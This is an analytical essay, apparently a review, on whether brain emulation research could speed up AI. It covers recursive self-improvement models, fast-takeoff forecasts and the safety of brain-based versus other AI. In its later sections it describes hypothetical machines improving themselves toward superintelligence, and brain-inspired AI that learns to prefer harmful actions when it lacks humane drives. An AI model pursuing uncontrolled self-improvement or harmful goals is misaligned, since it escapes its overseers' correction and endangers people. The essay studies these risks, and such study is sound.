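Several early ideas in AI came from the study of brains, but few recent ones have. The essay agrees that little has passed from neuroscience to AI, but says its argument does not depend on past transfer. Brain emulation has not got far, so there has been little to take from it.

That answer protects the argument from the historical record but gives up the most obvious source of evidence. The author relies instead on a comparison with AI safety research. Researchers who wanted to make AI safe had to study how powerful AI might work, and in the author's view, those who published their findings have sped up AI without making it safe. Byrnes agrees that many people have made a bad trade by accepting a little acceleration in return for safety. He thinks this is a reason for suspicion, but that each proposal still has to be examined. The comparison is also weakened by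 a difference in how easily companies can use the research. Safety researchers often work on the same kind of network that companies sell, so a company can adopt their results directly. A finding from brain tissue has to be translated into software first, and most such translations have disappointed.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a fly larva's wiring gave an artificial network at best a small advantage over random connections. So at least one kind of fragment, an insect's wiring without its ability to learn, has turned out to have little value for AI. But the result provides almost no evidence about a learning rule from the mammalian cortex, the fragment that people worry about most.

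### Wiring maps without learning rules

Most of the field's visible progress is in connectomes, which show a brain at one moment. Byrnes thinks that the cortex is mostly a system for learning and that even a complete map of a mouse's brain would therefore be only marginally useful for building a mouse-like intelligence. He adds that biologists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, as well as the cubic-millimetre map. A small laboratory can study a circuit that repeats throughout the cortex and measure its receptors and responses in detail. He doubts that a whole-brain map would reveal anything about a cortical column that such studies had missed.

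This argument about mapping is good but slightly alarming, because it implies that the data needed to work out the learning rule may already be published, with only the right theory missing. On that view, emulation research adds little danger because ordinary neuroscience has already added most of it. The essay's author, however, thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous fragments soon.

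The author also replies that a map alone would never produce a working emulation. A project that aims to build one must also measure how connections change, and once it does, the objection no longer applies. There is some uncertainty about the maps too, because human cortex might differ from mouse cortex in ways that suggest new designs, and a developer could combine the wiring with her own learning rule. The larva experiment suggests that exact wiring helps little when used this way, but nobody has tried it with a large piece of human cortex.

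### Frozen emulations beside today's AI

A frozen emulation of a human brain might give AI developers nothing they lacked, even though building one would be a major achievement. The essay's author expects such a model to be accurate for a second or perhaps 30 seconds, but not for ten minutes, because by then a real brain would have formed new memories and ideas. The author guesses that an emulation accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. Byrnes likewise thinks a copy would add little unless it could work out new things.

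The frozen emulation would also be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation needs 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

A developer might get around the cost by distilling the emulation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce what it does. If the brain divides neatly into regions, the developer could train on the activity of every simulated neuron, which carries far more information than a person's words and actions. The memo suggests that a few seconds of behaviour could be distilled for a modest sum compared with the cost of making the emulation. This is much less certain for months or years of behaviour, since the emulation might have to live through that time to generate the data. But language models already provide something close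 to an inexpensive imitation of a few seconds of thought.

Another reader of the essay imagined chaining together many short-lived copies, each working on part of a problem for a few seconds and handing its result to the next. The essay's author asked how a human copy that runs for 30 seconds would improve on an AI system that can work for longer, which seems the right question.

This objection succeeds against frozen emulations, but it strengthens the worry about learning rules, because it implies that most of what a brain could still offer AI is how it learns.

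### If AI gets there first

AI may improve too quickly for brain research to contribute. The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Human brain emulation would arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Schons, who took up emulation research mainly to limit the dangers of advanced AI, is now less certain that it would do so, given how fast AI is developing.

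Spillover needs only a fragment of the brain's methods, which could arrive much sooner than a whole emulation. Someone would still have to measure a learning rule, recognise what it was for, and turn it into software that beat the methods AI companies had by then. According to the memo, almost nobody is working seriously on the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. Extra money couldn't fix this quickly, because the field is tiny and would first have to train people and build laboratories. By the memo's estimate, new spending would have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

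The essay responds to people who think AI companies no longer need any help. Anyone who wants emulations in order to compete with AI must believe that brains can do something important that AI systems cannot. Researchers would have to put that ability into a computer to build the emulation, and AI companies could take it well before the emulation was finished. If brains have no such ability, there is little point in building emulations to compete with AI.

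The reply is effective against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but others want them for different reasons. An emulation of a particular person might be valuable because it had that person's memories or motives, even if it was worse than AI at every task. Schons also points to medical and scientific uses. Researchers with these aims can consistently believe that emulation is worthwhile and that AI developers can learn nothing from it.

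The weight of the objection also depends on what happens to ordinary AI. If its progress stalled, or governments agreed to halt it, brain research would become one of the main remaining sources of new methods. The essay's author fears this case in particular, because a ban on AI research that did not cover emulation projects would have a large gap.

### How $100 million becomes one day

As a measure of the danger, the memo estimates that spending $100 million on brain emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation is in an appendix that the memo credits to the AI model Claude and describes as rough.

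The method is to estimate how much of AI's progress comes from neuroscience, and then what share of that contribution the money would buy. Let $F_1$ be the fraction of AI progress due to neuroscience, $T$ the number of years until AGI, $S$ the yearly spending on neuroscience relevant to AI, and $I$ the new investment. Over $T$ years, neuroscience contributes $F_1 T$ years' worth of progress, and the investment is a fraction $I/(ST)$ of everything spent in that time. Multiplying the two gives

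$$\text{acceleration} = F_1 T \times \frac{I}{S\,T} = F_1 \times \frac{I}{S}$$

The date of AGI cancels out. If it is further away, neuroscience has longer to contribute but the $100 million is a smaller part of the total. The memo calls $I/S$ the second factor, $F_2$, and uses these values:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress ($F_1$) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
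| $100 million as a share of yearly spending ($F_2$) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product, as a fraction of a year | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The memo labels the last row as acceleration per year until AGI. That label cannot be right if the date cancels, because it would mean a ten-year wait gives eight days in the central case. The figures make sense as totals.

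$F_2$ is the less important of the two, though the memo is not consistent about it. The table assumes that relevant neuroscience costs $1–2 billion a year, but elsewhere the memo gives $2–4 billion, and elsewhere again about $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. The central estimate would rise to 2.2 days with $0.5 billion and fall to about nine hours with $3 billion.

$F_1$ varies tenfold in the table, and the evidence for it is a list of 20 major AI innovations. The memo judges that neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the artificial neural network and the convolutional network, weakly influenced five others, including temporal-difference learning and experience replay, and did not influence the remaining 13. It therefore estimates neuroscience's contribution at a generous 20% over the whole history of AI, about 5% over the past 15 years and close to nothing in the past five.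 It also argues that, because relevant neuroscience receives roughly 2% as much money as AI research, companies would be spending very badly if neuroscience contributed much more than that. The funding argument is weak because companies often neglect basic research that would take decades to pay off, as the memo partly concedes.

The average of past contributions may also be the wrong guide to a rare breakthrough. To account for one, the memo assumes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience makes a discovery that speeds AI up by five years. The expected gain is one year per decade, or 10%, which is the high value of $F_1$.

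By using $F_2$ in the multiplication, the memo assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to produce something AI developers can use than a dollar spent on neuroscience in general. The result depends on this unstated assumption. The essay takes the opposite view, that emulation research is dangerous because it aims directly at the mechanisms that make brains intelligent.

An expected acceleration of 0.21% of a year from $100 million is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 2,400 that the money leads to a breakthrough that brings AI forward by five years. If the chance were 1%, the expected acceleration would be 18 days, and if it were 10%, it would be six months. By the memo's formula, the $500 million that investors put into Flourish would speed AI up by about four days, and they presumably expect a larger effect than that.

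The memo's figure of one in 2,400 is a reasonable estimate for typical emulation research. It may be about right for a programme that only builds better microscopes, but it looks too low for one aimed at discovering how the cortex learns, so it should not reassure anyone about the most ambitious research. The average of one day also combines a very high chance of no effect with a small chance of a large one.

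### Signs that spillover had begun

The clearest sign that a fragment of the brain's methods had reached AI would be a system that improved because of a mechanism recently measured in a brain, and got worse when engineers replaced that mechanism with an ordinary one of the same size. The measurement would have to come before the improvement. Temporal-difference learning would not count, because it came before the dopamine recordings it matches.

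A network would provide evidence that brain wiring can help AI if it improved steadily as its connections were made more like a real brain's, and lost the improvement when they were shuffled. Researchers could run this test now by adding different amounts of deliberate error to fly connectomes. If accuracy made no difference even in tasks that flies are good at, better wiring maps would be unlikely to help AI.

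AI companies and emulation groups might change their behaviour before any result is published. The companies could start buying data on how synapses change, or hiring the few people who know how to measure it. An emulation group that had always published its work could suddenly stop. These would be weaker signs than a published result, because they would show only what people expected to find. The money behind Flourish is one such sign.

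Evidence could also count against the argument. Suppose biologists measured and published a learning rule in the mammalian cortex, in enough detail to predict how its synapses would change over several days. If capable engineers then spent a few years trying to use the rule and could not beat gradient descent on any important task, the most feared fragment of the brain's methods would have reached AI and made little difference.

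## How a machine built on brain principles could improve itself

Suppose engineers learned how the cortex learns and built a machine on that principle that could do research as well as a person. The worry about brain research is that this machine would help design a better one, which would be better still at designing the next. Whether this process speeds up or dies away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Nobody can measure this for a machine that doesn't exist, but in 2026 economists made a first rough estimate for ordinary AI.

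### From a clever designer to an intelligence explosion

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Since people designed it, it should be able to design something better than itself, and its successor could do the same.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out what this argument assumes. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His version runs:

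1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

By "soon after" he means within decades. Each step also assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way.

Chalmers supports the first step partly with brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulated human brain would count as AI. But emulation is not enough for the second step, which needs what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot produce geniuses by getting better at it. Similarly, making an emulation more accurate only makes it more like the person emulated. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers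 can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thinks emulations would help people find an extendible method, for instance by improving their understanding of how the brain works.

The third step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build one only 5% more intelligent than itself, which can build one only 2.5% more intelligent again. The series never ends, but the gains total about 21%.

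Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities would grow only to the extent that they depend on that one, so machines could become excellent programmers without becoming much wiser.

### Four ways for the machine to get better

A mind in a computer could improve itself by making copies of itself, running faster, changing itself by trial and error, or redesigning itself using an understanding of how it works. Only redesign requires knowing the brain's principles.

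| Route | Possible without understanding the emulation? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | yes | chips, and copies that repeat one another's work |
| Faster running | yes | chips, and work that doesn't speed up |
| Trial and error | yes, but slowly | the number of tests and the time each takes |
| Redesign | no | how hard the next improvement is to find |

Copying is the simplest way to improve. Once one emulated scientist existed, her owners could run a hundred copies of her without training anyone else. At 20,000 chips each, the central estimate for a human emulation, the hundred copies would need two million chips. They would all start with the same knowledge and habits, so they might often have the same idea.

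Running faster gives each copy more time to think. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined human-level AIs that needed two years of thinking to double the speed of computers. The next two years of thinking would then take one calendar year, the next six months, and the next three. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. But producing new chips also requires factory work, which would not speed up just because the designers did. If factory work took up a tenth of each design cycle, infinitely fast designers could shorten the cycle at most tenfold.

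Trial and error means changing something in a copy of the machine, testing the copy, and keeping the change if it does better. An experimenter could add neurons to the cortex, or make one type of receptor respond more strongly, without knowing why it helped. Evolution improved brains this way, but extremely slowly. Bostrom estimated that rerunning evolution would take $10^{30}$ to $10^{40}$ units of computing. In the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated in 2014 that $500 billion would buy about $10^{20}$ of those units. Starting from a working human brain would avoid nearly all of that computing, but the tests would still be slow. If 30 settings could each go up or down, they would have about a billion combinations, and an experimenter might have to let each altered copy study for months to find out whether it learned better.

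Redesigning a machine based on an understanding of how it works is different because one discovery can suggest the next. An engineer who knew the brain's learning rule could leave out whatever brain tissue needs only to stay alive, adapt the rule to what computer chips do well, and see where it wastes computation. She would also no longer need to run a whole emulation.

These routes can lead into each other. A thousand fast copies of a neuroscientist could study their own code and work out the principles their makers never found. An emulation that nobody understands could therefore still be redesigned eventually, though the copies would face the same difficulties as anyone else trying to explain a brain.

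### A model of speeding up and slowing down

Economists have a standard model for research that builds on itself, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In one common form,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing, and $R$ is the research effort put into improving it. The constant $k$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If it is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast, but if it is 0.5, they are only ten times as fast because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

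While people do the research, $R$ grows only when companies hire more of them. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so $R$ is proportional to $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k'A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the doubling before it. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the doublings get shorter. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research, sums this up. Self-improvement speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

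Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | $\beta = 0.8$, so $r = 1.25$ | $\beta = 1.25$, so $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 17.0 months |
| First ten doublings together | 70 months | about 25 years |
| Next ten doublings together | 17 months | about 139 years |

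With $r = 1.25$, infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 93 months. No software can become infinitely good, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process before then. With $r = 0.8$, the software never stops improving, but the second thousandfold gain takes longer than a human life. Both columns begin with the same year of progress, so one fast year after AI takes over the research would be very little evidence for either column over the other.

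*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that an intelligence explosion would begin when an improvement in AI's research ability generates enough extra progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. A machine could reach that point while still worse than people at many things, or pass human level without reaching it.

### A tenfold gain from a brain discovery

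Suppose a finding about the cortex made AI software ten times better overnight. In the model, $A$ rises tenfold, but $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so $r$ does not change.

If $r$ is 1.25, the discovery skips about 34 months of progress. The next doubling takes 7.6 months instead of 12, and the point at which the model breaks down is 58 months away instead of 93. If $r$ is 0.8, the discovery skips about 49 months, but the next doubling takes 21 months instead of 12. The software is far better than it would have been, but the easiest improvements are used up. A single discovery can therefore bring an explosion forward by years if one was coming anyway, but it cannot cause one if progress would otherwise die away.

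This conclusion assumes that the discovery draws on the same stock of ideas as earlier advances. A discovery about the brain could instead open up a new field where many improvements are still easy to find. That would lower $\beta$, at least for a while, and so raise $r$. Much of the disagreement about brain-based machines is about whether they would bring a one-off gain or make many further gains easy to find.

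### Limits from hardware and experiments

The model so far covers only the thinking involved in research and leaves out experiments, which take up much of AI researchers' budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the final training of its products used the other 10%.

Suppose thinking accounts for 60% of research effort and experiments for 40%, so that $R = A^{0.6}E^{0.4}$, where $E$ is the computing available for experiments. If $E$ is fixed, the exponent on $A$ falls from 1 to 0.6. In the case with $\beta = 0.8$, successive doublings would then take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months, so progress would slow instead of accelerating, even though $r$ is still 1.25. Better software might also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would loosen this limit. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried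 to estimate from company data how well thinking can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Some improvements may also help only on larger computers. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that much of the past progress in AI software was of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with $C = \min(A, T)\,T$, where $C$ is the AI's ability, $A$ is the quality of its software, and $T$ is the computing used to train it. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles $C$ from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further, to a million, adds nothing until someone builds a bigger computer.

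A third limit appears if AI is good at improving only some parts of its software. If a training run has two stages that each take 50 hours, and AI makes one instantaneous, the run still takes 50 hours. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI progress is likely to include such spurts, because AI can more easily improve things that it can check quickly.

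Even so, a limited explosion could be very large. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects software to improve between tenfold and a thousandfold before it needs slow and expensive hardware changes. The commenter worries most about a gain of around a hundredfold over six to twelve months, or a doubling every month or two. That is much slower than in older stories, where an AI improves ten-thousandfold within days, but it would leave people little time to react.

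The amount of hardware can also grow. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips to train even better AI. This loop is slower because people have to build factories and power stations, but it could keep progress going after the software gains run out.

### Byrnes's forecast of a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, who thinks the cortex runs a single fairly uniform learning algorithm, expects a much more abrupt takeoff than these models suggest. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that someone will eventually find a different, brain-like method that will. He expects that method to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years.

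Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah. The genome that specifies this design is small and changed little after humans and chimpanzees separated. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. He thinks AI companies make up for this with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

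He expects the brain-like method to need very little of either. He guesses that a machine could learn to human level with a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Ten H100 chips, each performing up to $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, could do this in 23 days, which roughly fits his guess that training would take a couple of weeks. The central estimate for running one human emulation is two thousand times as many chips. The machine would need fewer because it would use the brain's method without simulating its cells.

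Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years. He argues that language models become useful early because they begin by imitating people, but then have difficulty getting beyond what people already know. A brain-like machine would have to work things out for itself from the start, so its developers would already have solved most of the difficult problems by the time it could do anything that language models cannot.

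He compares this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it far beyond any human. A brain-like machine could then have more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity and many copies that share what they learn. If its developers got stuck, they could search the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already published for other methods the brain uses.

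The forecast does not depend on self-improvement. Bostrom describes the speed of progress as the effort put into improving an AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect a fast takeoff usually assume that AI will supply a rapidly growing amount of effort. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low, so a small human team would be enough, and self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short process. In the growth model's terms, he expects a new field in which $\beta$ is very small until the machine is already superintelligent.

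### The case for gradual progress

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a better method than today's may exist but doubts that it would arrive all at once. The commenter expects developers to have a poor version first, run it on the huge data centres built for language models, and combine it with those models wherever that helped. Someone would then automate large parts of AI research in this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

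A machine with a simple core could still take a long time to develop. The reply estimates that a 30-page guide could explain the main ideas behind modern language models, yet it took many years of research to make them as good as they are. The brain also appears more complicated than a language model. Developers could also train a brain-like machine to imitate people, even though brains rely on imitation much less than language models do. The machine would then become useful earlier, while it was still weak.

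Board games are mixed evidence. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. But the reply estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from the level of a skilled amateur to far above the best human. It expects AI research to be harder, with each tenfold increase in computing moving an AI only about 1.2 standard deviations up the range of human ability. At that rate, an improvement of 5.5 standard deviations, the reply's estimate for the whole climb in Go, would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

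Byrnes answers that something specific would have to slow the process down, and he cannot see what it would be. The reply suggests that the need to improve efficiency would slow it. The first brain-like machines might need a thousand times as much computing as a person's brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a series of separate discoveries.

In the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, observed that technology almost always improves smoothly. She thought brain emulation might instead bring a sudden jump, because people would be "stealing" a finished design from nature instead of working it out piece by piece. Partial progress might bring no gain, just as a burglar who slowly gets better at picking locks gains nothing until the safe opens. Christiano agreed that emulation was particularly likely to cause a jump, but he saw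 a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. If people learn principles along the way, they will probably use them to build better AI, and the jump will be smaller.

Byrnes's forecast depends on the method being simple, requiring little compute to train, and being useless until it is nearly finished. Each is possible, but the cortex is direct evidence only that some powerful learning method exists.

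### What AI contributed to AI research by late 2026

AI systems that aren't modeled on brains already do much of the work of AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on a June 2026 paper by Anthropic about its own engineering, where Claude wrote so much code that human review had become the bottleneck. When one part of a process speeds up, the next slowest part limits the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time and now takes none, she gets only twice as much done.

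Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic in which the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code measure the amount of work, not its value, so research may not have advanced eight times as fast.

Other measures have also risen. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. On tests of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they usually failed at complicated debugging.

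These results count against one part of Byrnes's forecast, that language models would remain ordinary tools like a code editor. They provide little evidence about how a brain-like method would behave.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to speed up without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

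$$r \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and $\varepsilon_C$ is the number of points that come from a given proportional gain in software efficiency. They took $r$ to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They estimated $\varepsilon_C$ at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%.

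To find the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration, since that would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

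The fourfold figure is based on people's estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, would give only about 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. They list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, $r$ would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below their figure of 9%. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is the best reading of poor data. They expect the effect of each extra point to keep rising.

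Faster progress at AI research might also not extend to other kinds of work. AI could become very good at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress could stall, though the company thinks this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. AI could keep making research more efficient while people choose the direction, so that 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI could take over its own improvement completely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the automated workforce 100 times larger. How much that would speed up progress depends on $\lambda$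 and on how many experiments the extra workers could run.

### What knowledge of the brain would add

AI can already help improve AI, so a self-improvement loop could start without brain research. Such research could still strengthen the loop in a few ways.

A more efficient learning rule would be a one-off gain, with the effects already described. A rule that learned from much less data or computing could do more, because each experiment would need less computing. In the example where experiments make up 40% of research effort, a fixed supply of computing prevented an explosion. But if each software advance also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, the time per doubling could begin to shrink again.

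A brain-like method might also help progress spread from narrow tasks to broad ones. People can learn a new job from a few examples and keep learning as they do it, which is what AI would need for work that has no quick test. But ordinary AI research might find such a method first. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI good only at improving benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps learning while in use.

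AI could also speed up brain research by proposing learning rules for experimenters to test, though experiments that follow learning over days would still take days. If the published papers already contain most of what is needed, as Byrnes's argument implies, a good enough AI could find the brain's learning rule by reading them, and slow laboratory work would cause little delay.

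## Whether brain-based machines would be safer, and which brain research to pursue

How much harm a self-improving machine could do depends on its goals as well as on how fast it improves. Some people support brain emulation because they expect a copy of a decent person to care about others from the start, whereas engineers would have to build that concern into any other machine. But this argument applies only to a nearly complete copy, and a machine that used just some of the brain's methods might be the most dangerous kind.

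### Three kinds of machine

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared human emulations, brain-inspired AI, and AI designed without the brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reassessed the comparison three years later. The main differences are these:

| | Faithful human emulation | Brain-inspired AI | AI designed without the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
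| Where its values come from | the person copied | its developers, plus any human drives they manage to include | its developers and its training data |
| How well people can predict it | about as well as they can predict a person | poorly, because it is neither a person nor a clean design | well in principle, but only partly so far |
| What happens when someone modifies it | it may stop thinking or caring as the person did | changes may have effects nobody expects | engineers can retrain and retest it, but its goals may still shift |

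An emulation of a compassionate person would start out compassionate, but people can also be selfish and cruel. 80,000 Hours adds that human motives might not last in an environment as strange as a computer. *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, says that copying someone's values may take more accuracy than making a copy that can do useful work. One commenter on the guide proposed elephants as a gentler model than humans because they don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

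People have long experience of judging one another, and Eth expects psychologists and psychiatrists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. Researchers would also probably emulate worms and mice before people, which would give society some warning. Psychology would help much less with a machine that learned as a human does but had goals no human has.

Bostrom and Eth pictured programmers designing the third kind of machine, AI not based on the brain, from the ground up, which could have made it easy to understand. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are huge trained networks that researchers can only partly explain, so this kind of AI is now hard to understand too. According to the 2026 memo on emulation and AI, these systems have also learned a detailed picture of human values from human writing. Brain-inspired AI may still be the least safe of the three, but its disadvantage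 is probably smaller than it seemed in 2017.

An emulation's owners would soon want to make it faster or cleverer, and nobody has experience with people changed in this way. Eth expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be, though every change would carry some risk to their values. The memo's author is more pessimistic, because small changes in brain chemistry already alter personality and making a person far more intelligent would be a much larger change.

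### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's J-curve

Bostrom ranked brain-inspired AI as the least safe because it would combine the weaknesses of the other two. It would be messier than a machine designed from scratch, so engineers would find it harder to align, meaning to give it the goals they want. It would also lack the compassion and other safeguards that an emulation copies from a person.

Eth accepts this ranking and draws it as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to a human brain. Safety falls at first, because a more brain-like machine is messier. The machine starts to have human values of its own only when it is close to a complete copy, and safety then rises steeply to above its starting level. If the curve is right, a project that stopped most of the way to an emulation could produce something more dangerous than AI that was not based on the brain at all.

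The curve treats similarity as a single quantity, so it doesn't show which human features a machine has, and that matters most. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain between brain-inspired AI and a true emulation, and Schons expects the first human emulations to be of this kind. Such a machine could have all the drives that people share but no individual memories, or all the memories but none of the drives. These two machines would be equally incomplete but would behave very differently.

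Eth also thinks emulations could tolerate minor mistakes, because brains are resilient. The memo gives evidence for and against this. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. But common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, drugs such as Valium impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. A slightly wrong emulation might therefore stay coherent and capable while its personality changed, as if the person had taken a drug for years.

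### How a copy could be able without being humane

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from experience and parts that supply innate drives, which explains how a brain-based machine could have ability without humane values. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the first a learning subsystem, which can learn almost anything, and the second a steering subsystem, which determines what the learning subsystem has to learn.

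In the temporal-difference method described earlier, the learner adjusts its predictions according to the reward $r$. A brain's innate drives supply much of that reward. As a toy example, suppose that

$$r = g - k\,d$$

where $g$ is what the learner gains from an action, $d$ is the distress the action causes someone else, and $k$ is how unpleasant the learner's drives make that distress. One action gains 10 and causes 5 units of distress, while another gains 8 and causes none. If $k$ is 1, the rewards are 5 and 8, and the machine learns to choose the harmless action. If $k$ is 0, the rewards are 10 and 8, and it learns to choose the harmful one. The learning rule is identical in both cases and works equally well.

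Real drives are far more complicated than a single number, and nobody knows how human drives produce compassion. An engineer who had only the cortex's learning rule would have to invent her own reward, perhaps a test score or a company's profits.

Copying an adult's cortex would not fully solve this. The copy might keep the person's habits of kindness at first, because an adult has already learned them. But if it kept learning without the drives that had supported those habits, it could gradually lose them. An emulation frozen so that it could not learn would not lose them this way.

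The 2026 essay against emulation research argues that a humane copy of a brain would need a long list of features, including particular cell types, circuits and slow chemical changes. A copy missing one of them might work but be dangerous to other people. The essay gives only fanciful examples, and by its own account, real cases of people with unusual brains would be better evidence. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if every copy that was not humane was also useless.

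Filling the gaps in a copy with machine learning would make this worse if, as the essay's author argues, each trained part adds ability faster than it adds likeness to a person. Each trained part also replaces something copied from a human with something no human has, which weakens the reason for trusting the copy. Training the model to imitate people doesn't solve the problem, because a network can imitate someone well without working the way that person does, and may then behave differently from them in situations its training didn't cover.

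Some researchers propose relying almost entirely on training. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a plan to "upload" a mouse without fully understanding its brain. The researchers would film and record the mouse throughout its life and infer a network that behaved as it did. They would then scan the brain and test whether the network reacted to new tasks as the mouse had. They estimated the cost at about $10 million. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even if either model matched its data closely, researchers might learn little from it about the values a similar copy of a person would have.

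### One dangerous transition or two

Even a perfectly humane emulation might not end the danger. Bostrom expected AI not modeled on the brain to eventually become more powerful than emulations, because the brain's design would limit how far anyone could improve them. People who built emulations first would therefore face two dangerous transitions, one when emulations arrived and another when more capable AI did, rather than the single transition they would face if AI came first.

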